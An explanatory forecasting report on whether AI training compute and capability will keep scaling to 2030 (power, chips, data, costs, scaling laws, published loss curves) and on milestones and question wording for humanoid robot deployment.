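# Forecasting whether today's AI methods will keep scaling and when humanoid robots will follow

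## What is being forecast

Developers build most of the artificial intelligence (AI) in use in 2026 by training very large neural networks on very large amounts of data, with more computing power every year. Researchers disagree about how long this method will keep producing better systems. They also disagree about when humanoid robots, machines with roughly human arms, hands and proportions, will take on the physical work that software alone cannot do. The two forecasts are linked because developers increasingly train the software that controls the robots in the same way. Estimating how much work machines will do in 2040, or how fast economies will grow by then, requires both forecasts.

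### How current AI works

A neural network is a mathematical function with layers of simple units that loosely resemble neurons. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the model then receives enormous quantities of text, images or audio and learns to predict them. After each error, the training algorithm shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The finished model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts data it has never seen, so lower is better.

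A pretrained model can continue almost any text but is awkward to use, so developers refine it, partly on selected examples and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and is rewarded for success, which makes similar attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often supply the reward. Inference compute is the computing power a model needs to answer or act once people are using it. It was long little more than a running cost, but newer "reasoning" models write out chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so using more inference compute has become a way to get better answers. In this report, "the current approach" means pretraining on broad data with growing amounts of computing power, followed by reinforcement learning.

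Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As an illustration, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

"Scaling" means increasing model size, data and compute together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, treats compute as the main driver. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, says that better algorithms and data matter chiefly because they let developers use more compute. Better algorithms and data also produce efficiency gains, which means the same capability takes less compute. A laboratory can reach a given capability with ten times the chips or with a tenfold efficiency gain, and an observer who sees only the finished model cannot tell which it was.

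### Arms and humanoids

Factories have used robots for decades, and nearly all of them are arms. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) follows the international standard in defining an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes. A typical arm welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. It can do this without understanding anything because engineers have arranged the factory around it.

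IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) defines humanoids partly by their ability to work in places designed for people, with no changes to those places. To do this, a robot has to perceive a cluttered room, decide what to do and correct its own mistakes, so its prospects depend heavily on AI. Humanoids also compete with other machines. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed autonomous robots of every shape and found that in industry the humanoid form is rarely the best one for the job. Amazon's Vulcan, which picks fragile and rigid items from warehouse storage at close to human speed, is a fixed arm. Forecasting that robots will do some job is therefore a weaker claim than forecasting that humanoids will do it.

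As of December 2026, AI software is far ahead of humanoid robots. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, models that plan and use software tools with little supervision, reliably completed some programming tasks of about half an hour. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Humanoids do single tasks at a few sites. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' Digit, which has moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia, and Figure's robots, which loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over 11 months. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has started "early production" of its Optimus and plans to ship to customers in 2027. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the market as a whole as still in research, development and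 pilots.

### Three claims inside "AI will keep scaling"

People who disagree about whether AI will keep scaling often mean different things by it. One claim is that the inputs will keep growing, meaning money, chips, electricity and the training compute they provide. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010 and expects a similar pace to 2030, unless investors lose confidence, regulators intervene, or chips or power run short. This is a claim about industry, and it could hold even if the resulting models are disappointing.

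Another claim is that AI will keep getting more capable as inputs grow. Epoch AI argues that once performance on a task starts to improve with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. This argument covers only tasks that already show progress, and Epoch AI concedes that nobody knows how much more scaling general intelligence would need, or whether scaling would be enough. A lack of progress so far is also a poor guide to the future. Reinforcement learning for reasoning brought sudden gains on several benchmarks, and Epoch AI regards such breakthroughs as inherently hard to predict.

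The remaining claim is that the current approach stays dominant, which depends on how it compares with its rivals. It could keep improving and still lose to something that improves faster, or it could stall and keep its lead because nothing else works. A rival counts as an "other approach" if it rejects or replaces a central part of the current one, and borderline cases need settling in advance. For example, a forecaster who counted the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models as a new approach would say that the old one has already lost. Epoch AI treats it as more scaling, because the technique worked only after models had grown large enough and because using more compute for it gives better results. It also falls inside the current approach as defined above.

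An event that could settle each claim:

1. Inputs. By 31 December 2030, Epoch AI's published estimates include a model with at least 1,000 times the training compute of the largest model released by the end of 2025.
2. Capability. By 31 December 2030, an outside evaluator compares two models that one developer built by the same methods, the larger with at least ten times the training compute. On unseen tasks that take a skilled person a week or more, the larger fails at least a quarter less often.
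3. Dominance. On 31 December 2035, at least four of the top five systems on a public capability index, which the forecasters choose beforehand, have at their core a large neural network that developers pretrained on broad data and refined by reinforcement learning.

Other thresholds would also be defensible. A thousandfold rise in five years requires growth of just under four times a year, slightly below Epoch AI's historical range. The capability event holds methods fixed so that efficiency gains are not mistaken for the effect of scale. Its weakness is that it depends on a developer disclosing enough, so if nobody publishes a suitable comparison, the question should be voided rather than scored as "no".

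Separating the claims also exposes some overconfidence, because a forecaster can be fairly sure of each one when the odds of all of them holding are only about even. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives an 80% chance that inputs stay on trend, an 80% chance that capability follows if they do, and a 75% chance that the current approach still leads in 2035 if both hold. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%.

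### From a video to a wage bill

"When will humanoid robots arrive?" also needs to be made more specific, because "arrive" could refer to any of three milestones. The first is a demonstration, such as a video of a robot performing a task. The second, which is harder, is a robot doing the task for a paying customer without a person watching over it. The third is large numbers of robots doing the task for less than a worker costs, which would begin to change the economy.

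Rivière and Denain grade tasks on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment, and production deployment. Figure's humanoid sorted packages on a conveyor for an hour in an unedited recording, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. That is much better evidence than the usual edited clip, but they still rated it only "validated in lab". Their definition of cleaning a kitchen is a good test for a demonstration: load the dishwasher and start it, clean and put away other items, and clear visible debris from the cooking surfaces. As of February 2026, no robot had done all of this. The event to forecast could be that, before the end of 2028, a humanoid does all of it in a home absent from its training data, in one unedited take, with an independent observer present and no teleoperation (remote control by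 a person).

A forecast of unsupervised paid work should specify who the customer is, because Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, reports that government subsidies, strategic investments and supply-chain partnerships drove most real-world projects in 2025. A suitable event is that, before the end of 2030, a customer with no financial tie to the maker pays for at least 1,000 humanoids that work for six months with less than one human intervention per robot per eight-hour shift. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan of similar size for warehouses over four years, subject to successful trials. Some robots already meet the intervention standard on very narrow tasks. According to Rivière and Denain, DYNA Robotics' system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help.

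Cheapness is the milestone people most often misjudge, because they look at the price of the robot instead of the cost of the work it finishes. Fortune (2026) gives Bank of America's estimate of $35,000 for the parts of a Chinese humanoid in 2025, and $90,000 to $100,000 as the production cost of a Western one at the pilot stage. Suppose that purchase, repairs and power come to $100,000 over three years, and that the robot works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year. That makes 14,400 hours at about $7 each. If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, the work a person does in an hour costs about $28. Adding a remote operator who earns $20 an hour and looks after four robots raises that to about $48. Every input in this example except the speed is invented, but it shows how speed and supervision can raise the cost of work when the hardware stays the same. The event to forecast should therefore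 be that, before the end of 2035, at least one million humanoids do paid manual work at a full cost per task below that of local human labour, according to audited or official figures.

### How wording moves the answer

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee argues that humanoid robots are nowhere near what would be needed to replace people. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra objects to the idea that they do not exist yet, because factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of them. Lee agrees, and Cotra grants that the robots are not very useful now. They agreed on the facts but used "humanoid robots" differently, since Cotra was counting units while Lee meant useful workers.

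Definitions of "humanoid" often differ on whether a robot needs legs. The market research firm IDC counts machines of human-like or semi-human form, typically with a torso, head and two arms, according to Tarre (2026), *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*. A two-armed robot on wheels can qualify under that definition, but not under the prediction-market question *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* on Manifold, which requires each robot to walk on two legs, have hands that grip, and run for an hour without external power. Since wheels are cheaper and steadier than legs on a flat factory floor, a forecaster could correctly predict a million useful machines and still lose the bet. The milestones above include wheeled robots. Definitions can also be too broad. The American import restriction of July 2026 was reported as a rule about humanoids, but it also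 covers robot vacuum cleaners and lets models with existing approval keep shipping, according to IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026). Whether the United States has "banned foreign humanoids" therefore depends on how the question is worded.

Teleoperation matters at least as much, because a question that omits the word "autonomous" can resolve "yes" with almost no automation. Wang expects the first true commercial deployments to involve remote operators, in dangerous places and where wages differ greatly between regions. These robots could do valuable work, but a person would still be doing the job remotely.

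A forecast must also specify what to count. Sellers reports IDC's estimate that about 30% of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into real-world work. TechNode (2026) gives more than 70% for "industrial and commercial applications" over the same six months, and Counterpoint Research (2026) gives 13% for manufacturing and 5% for logistics. The firms count somewhat different totals, but that cannot explain a gap this wide. The more likely explanation is that their categories differ, since a robot rented to dance at a shopping centre is in commercial use but does no factory or warehouse work. Production capacity is an even looser measure. Owens quotes Elon Musk as saying that Tesla's line can make a million robots a year, but that reaching that rate will take a year or longer.

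Vague criteria can raise a probability. Metaculus forecasters gave 74% to *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, a question about a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. They listed uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors making "yes" more likely, so part of the 74% may reflect an expectation that the question will be judged leniently.

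The best-known live question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how much can hang on one clause. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, put it to Metaculus, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria. A single unified system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert-style questioning by human judges fails to expose it as a machine;
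- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions across many subjects;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Leading models already score above 90% on undergraduate-level exams like those in the criteria, as Bengio and colleagues note, so most of the remaining doubt concerns the Turing test and the toy Ferrari. An AI that did every desk job in the world would not meet the criteria if it could not build the toy Ferrari. This requirement is still easier than it looks, because the system may use any suitable actuators, not just a humanoid robot, and needs to succeed only once, however slow or expensive the attempt. By the standards of the robot milestones, that would be a demonstration. The question could even resolve without a demonstration,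 since a credible statement from the developers that their system can do all four things, or a majority vote of a three-person committee, would also satisfy the criteria.

The robotic requirement probably affects the date. In 2026, Metaculus listed a median of November 2030 for this question, against September 2027 for its "weakly general" counterpart, which has no such requirement. The other criteria differ too, so the three-year gap doesn't reflect only how long forecasters expect robots to take. The question's text has also changed over time. A copy from February 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the 90% average on the exam questions, while the Manifold version still adds a minimum of 75% in every subject, so people who believe they are betting on the same question may be betting on different criteria.

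### The order of the steps

We first estimate how much training compute the largest models will use by 2030, given the available money, chips and power. We then estimate how much capability that compute will produce. Extending the forecast through the 2030s is harder because growth at today's rates may become unaffordable. To assess the claim that today's methods will dominate, we also examine other approaches and how much funding they have.

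The next questions are what humanoid robots will be able to do and how many of them companies will build and put to work. The answers inform an estimate of the lag between AI doing most desk work at human level and humanoid robots doing most manual work at competitive cost. Surveys, expert panels and the record of past predictions provide a check on the dates before they are used to forecast automation and economic growth.

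## Projecting training compute to 2030

The simplest way to project training compute is to start with the largest training run so far and apply an assumed growth rate. It is harder to check whether anyone could supply the electricity, chips, data and money that the projected run would need.

### The record and its growth

The largest known training run produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may exist. Some of the known figures are rough because, when developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average,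 which equals only about seven months of growth if compute grows four times a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table below projects training compute four years ahead, to the end of 2030, treating September's figure as the level at the end of 2026.

| Growth per year | Multiplier over four years | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
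|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 625 | 5.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 4 times | 256 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 3 times | 81 | 7.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2 times | 16 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Assuming a growth factor of 4 instead of 2 makes the 2030 training run 16 times larger, so the growth rate affects the projection far more than any likely error in the starting point.

The recent growth rate depends on the starting point. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, the record for training compute grew about 3 times a year. But Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had already reached 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and the known record has only doubled in the 19 months since, or about 1.6 times a year. A slowdown this recent would barely change a trend line fitted from 2020. However, Grok-3 was unusually large for its time, which makes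 the growth since then look slow. Taken alone, the record supports a rate of about 3 times a year, though the true rate may be lower.

### The 2024 forecast so far

The best-known projection is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024. It tested whether physical limits would stop training compute from growing about 4 times a year. The researchers estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data a single developer could obtain by 2030, then calculated the largest training run that each of these, and communication delays, would allow. They concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-4, would probably be feasible, with power the most likely limit, followed by chips. They mostly did not consider whether anyone would pay for such a run.

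So far the forecast has held up fairly well. Its reference model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was released in July 2024 and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Growth of 4 times a year would bring that to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra used slightly more. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would then require growth of 3.8 times a year.

The forecast in the 2025 report *AI in 2030* looks less likely to hold. Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest then available. The largest known model of 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a thousandfold rise means about 5 × 10²⁹. That is also the threshold for the earlier claim about inputs. The record less than doubled over the following year, so reaching the threshold by 2030 now requires compute to grow by a factor of 4.8 a year, up from just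 under 4.

### Electric power

The 2024 power calculation starts with the 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these cut the power requirement by a factor of 24. The run would therefore draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). All the data centres in the United States together drew an average of about 20 GW at the time.

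On the supply side, the researchers assumed that American data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one run. Allowing for error in each step gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP if the company could spread the work over many sites.

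Two later studies estimated how much power AI would demand. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. They divided the growth in compute by expected gains in energy efficiency and run length, which gave power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) extended past trends in those machines. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, it projected that the leading cluster of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI contributed to all of them and they extend overlapping trends. *Scaling Intelligence* did not model whether utilities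 could deliver the power.

A projection from the International Energy Agency (IEA) is a more independent check. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's November projection that data centres worldwide will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Three quarters of that 500 terawatt-hour increase averages 43 GW of new AI demand. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI and EPRI assume for AI capacity, American AI demand grows by about 21 GW.

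The size of the largest run depends on how much of this power one developer can devote to it. The 2024 assumptions give one developer a third of the total and a single run 80% of that, or a little under 6 GW, which is close to what 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires. But 80% looks too high, because according to the EPRI study, AI power use currently divides about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the largest run got a third of its developer's power, it would have about 2.4 GW, enough for roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which matches the table's result for growth of 3 times a year. This calculation is crude, and somewhat pessimistic because it leaves out existing AI data centres, but it suggests that growth of 4 times a year would be hard to achieve.

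### How long construction takes

Companies cannot get all of this power quickly, even if they can pay for it. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but Epoch AI noted in 2024 that new transmission lines typically took about ten years and that new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the American grid. Data centres that avoid the longest of these delays are faster to build. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes 2.1 years.

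Suppose a developer wants to release a record model in December 2030, after six months of training and three months of testing. The cluster has to be running by March 2030, so with these build times, construction of a new site has to begin by about February 2028. Satellite photographs and building permits from early 2028 should therefore narrow the forecast considerably.

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that longer construction times will slow the growth of compute. For illustration, if each tenfold increase in the largest cluster used to take 1.5 years and the next takes 2.5 years, growth would fall from 4.6 times a year to 2.5 times a year. The argument is strongest if investors wait to see how one generation of models performs before they pay for the next generation of sites. A company that started the next site before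 the last one opened would get its first large cluster late, but would not necessarily grow more slowly afterwards. Still, some waiting seems likely because sites cost tens of billions of dollars.

The length of training runs also limits growth in compute. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. That trend cannot continue for long, because runs would exceed about nine months around 2027 and finish with outdated methods and chips. If compute is growing 5 times a year, losing a third of the doublings would slow growth to 2.9 times a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but only if they have the power and money to run them.

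### Chips

In 2024, chip production was limited mainly by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and by high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds the processor. Silicon production was less of a constraint, because 2 million H100s would have used only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to let production grow 30% to 100% a year. By 2030, that would make the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s available for training. The middle estimate was 100 million, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

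Supply has grown quickly since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That matches the top of the range forecasters expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. But Epoch AI finds that growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed, from about 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times a year since 2024. Packaging and memory remain in short supply, and the IEA lists both among the constraints on data centres.

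If the largest run grows faster than the world's stock of chips, it has to use a rising share of them. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a leading run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity. Suppose that the stock grows 2.5 times a year, or 39 times in four years, and that run length stays the same. If the largest run grew 3 times a year, its share would reach about 5% after four years, and at 4 times a year it would reach 16%. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and users combined. The starting share may have fallen since the 2025 estimate, because the stock has grown faster than the largest run. But even if it has halved, growth of 4 times a year would bring the share to 8%. A developer could do this only by becoming much larger relative to its rivals or by diverting compute from its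 customers for months.

### Data and communication delays

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web has about 500 trillion after duplicates are removed, or roughly 30 times as many. It converted that stock into compute using Chinchilla scaling, a rule named after a 2022 DeepMind model, under which model size and data should grow in equal proportion. A training run with 30 times the data would therefore use a model 30 times larger and need 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

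Text alone would support about threefold annual growth in training compute to 2030, but not fourfold. This estimate is uncertain because the stock of text could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, depending on what counts as usable. Images and video might add about as much data as text. After accounting for other media, repeated use of the same data and losses from quality filtering, the researchers estimated that data would limit training runs to between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP.

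They left out synthetic data, meaning training material that AI models generate themselves. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, and it takes a lot of compute. By their rough estimate, generating a whole training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself. For AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network. Using synthetic data to make up for a shortage of text could therefore increase demand for chips. Models trained heavily on their own output may also stagnate or get worse. Developers still have several ways around a shortage of text, far more than they have for a shortage of electricity.

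Communication delays are the least pressing limit. During training, a cluster processes data in batches and updates the model after each one. Chips can share the work within a batch, but batches must run one after another, and within each batch the calculation passes through the model's layers in order. Larger batches help only up to a point. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would cap a nine-month run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least five times the largest figure in the table.

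Distance matters little when training across several sites. Synchronising an update over an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop around the United States would take about 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, that would be enough for a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Link capacity is a tighter limit, at 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but companies can lay more fibre for much less than the chips cost. A developer that lacks enough power at one site can therefore probably train across several.

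### Money

The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of power and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At that price per gigawatt, the 6 GW that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires would cost about $190 billion, close to the $200 billion that Pilz and colleagues projected. As PYMNTS reports, they thought that developers could probably raise that much, and pointed to commitments such as Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI data centres in the United States. Stargate's money is meant to be spread over many data centres, though.

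A single training run costs much less than the cluster it uses, because the chips are used for other work afterward. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more AI computing power each year, a fivefold gain over four years. The largest run would therefore cost about 52 times as much in 2030 as in 2026 if training compute grows fourfold each year, 16 times as much if it triples, and 3 times as much if it doubles. If GPT-6 Astra's run cost $1 billion, a figure assumed here for illustration, the largest run in 2030 would cost $52 billion, $16 billion or $3 billion, respectively. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. A $16 billion run in 2030 therefore seems manageable, but a $52 billion run would cost more than everything Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

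Anthropic's bill has been quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's has been tripling. Four more years at that pace would take Anthropic's from $40 billion to about $10 trillion a year, which no company could pay. Spending growth has to slow, but it could do so before or after 2030.

Debt makes an early slowdown more likely. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of it could spread. Companies would probably finish sites that were nearly complete even if they could no longer borrow. But a record training run in 2030 needs sites that break ground in 2027 and 2028, and those would be at risk.

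### Developers may not want the largest run

Developers may choose to use less compute than these limits allow. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That threshold is about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's figure. Where better methods can substitute for this much compute, a developer can stay competitive without a record-size training run. But the same methods would also make a record-size run more productive, so they might encourage larger runs. Which effect is stronger depends on how much extra compute improves a model, which the next section discusses.

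Developers may also deliberately limit their training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such limits, efficiency gains would shrink the largest runs, because a developer would reach the limit with less compute. Anthropic has already delayed one pretraining run to January 2027. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If that were the largest run of 2027, the compute used in the largest run would grow only 1.6-fold that year.

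### Announcements and company totals

Many forecasts go wrong by counting announced projects as if they were built. The IEA reports that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, and it expects that some will never be built. Even a signed contract may not deliver all the power it promises. According to Epoch AI, Amazon had a deal in 2024 for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two utilities tried to limit it to 300. A safer method is to count sites under construction, add the usual delays, and give all other projects a probability well below one. For example, Meta's Hyperion should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest known site today, but a forecast should allow for a late opening.

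Companies also divide their compute among many uses instead of putting it all into one training run. The 2024 report noted that the H100s expected to ship that year could power a run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Two years later, the largest known run is less than a sixth of that, because the chips went to many owners who used them for many things. xAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. On the same assumptions as the earlier example of 100,000 chips, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than five times GPT-6 Astra's total, but no one is known to have used it for such a run. Companies need chips to serve customers, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that the big developers also put a lot of their compute into experiments to find out which training recipes work best.

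### A working estimate

Several of these calculations, including those for power and web text, give about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is too high for a central forecast, because the power and web-text calculations estimate what a determined developer could manage, and developers have lately been using less than they could. A reasonable median for the largest known run by the end of 2030 is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-6 Astra, which requires growth of 2.7 times a year. An 80% range runs from 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with the 2024 forecast of what would be feasible at the top. A reasonable probability for the thousandfold rise over 2025 is below 5%.

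## Converting compute into capability

If the largest training run of 2030 uses about 50 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, a forecaster still has to estimate what the resulting model can do. Forecasters usually start by converting compute into pretraining loss with a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They then extrapolate from what earlier models could do at various losses. The first step works fairly well, but the second is much less reliable, partly because developers keep improving their models after pretraining, and pretraining loss doesn't measure those gains.

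### From compute to loss

An evaluator measures loss by showing the model unseen text and noting the probability it gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

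The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

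DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.08 and its data term is 0.16, so its predicted loss is about 1.94. Scaling can remove only those two terms, which add up to a reducible loss of about 0.25.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. For a given amount of compute C, the loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms of the reducible loss then shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published constants, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70. In the Chinchilla example, the reducible loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, and the total loss would fall by only 4%.

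A run with 50 times GPT-6 Astra's compute would cut the reducible loss by about 45% if methods stayed the same. Each further tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, so if compute grows at a steady rate and nothing else changes, loss should fall by less each year.

The formula has no term for better methods. Its constants hold only for the kind of model and text that the researchers used, so a loss of 1.94 on DeepMind's web text is not comparable to a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code. The formula also does not show what a model can do at a given loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but such forecasts require earlier models whose abilities are already known. When OpenAI published its losses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss,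 as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

### The losses OpenAI and Anthropic published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses of the company's base models, which have only been pretrained. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is what to track.

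The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that the loss then barely moved for almost three years, until after GPT-5.2 in December 2025, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model, at 0.876. The loss fell quickly in 2026. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

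METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of the 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other reasonable fits give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

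Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer line reaches 0.70 around April 2027 and the older line reaches it in the second half of 2029, so a forecaster who picks the wrong line will be off by more than two years.

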